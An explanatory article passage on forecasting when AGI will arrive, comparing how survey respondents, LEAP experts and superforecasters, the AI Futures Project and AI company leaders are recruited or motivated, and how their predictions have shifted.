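So AI has lately reached benchmarks sooner than forecasters predicted, while every AGI prediction that has come due was too early. Both can be true if AI keeps passing tests sooner than expected but each test turns out to require less general intelligence than people thought. Simon and Newell, for example, might well have considered a chess champion nearly a thinking machine. Forecasters who were surprised by AI's mathematics in 2026 should therefore expect more surprises of that kind, but they shouldn't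 assume that AGI will arrive sooner by as many years as the mathematics did.

### Who forecasts, and what they stand to gain

Every group of forecasters has biases, and they don't all point in the same direction.

AI Impacts has taken the most care over who answers its surveys. According to its *FAQ*, in 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only vaguely and offered payment to encourage replies. About 15% took part. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so the forecast date would probably have been slightly earlier if everyone had replied. But publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

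LEAP chose experts whom policymakers would likely consult. They tend to be prominent, with established careers, and many don't work with the newest models every day. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which leaves little time for a question as hard as when AGI will arrive. But most of them don't depend on a particular answer for their income.

LEAP's superforecasters earned the title mainly by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. Its questions were about world events, where predicting little change is often right. That habit leads to large errors when a quantity doubles every few months, which may explain why they underestimated AI the most. They seem to be correcting for it. LEAP's forecasters rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale twice between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The superforecasters' average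 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts' rise from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters also now expect AGI three years earlier than the experts do.

Groups such as the AI Futures Project probably attract people who expect AGI soon, because those who expect it to be far away have less reason to spend their careers forecasting it. Lifland and colleagues also want companies to pause or slow development, and an early date makes that more urgent. But they publish the calculations behind their forecasts. They also moved their dates later when they thought the evidence called for it, a few months after their scenario became famous, which a group that only wanted to cause alarm would not have done.

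The leaders of AI companies have the most to gain from predicting early dates, which helps them raise money and hire staff. They also know things that outsiders don't, because they see models months before release. By early 2025, when Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. Todd's comparison suggests that events take one to three times as long as such people predict. If that held for longer forecasts, which nobody has been able to test, AGI would arrive between about 2030 and 2040.
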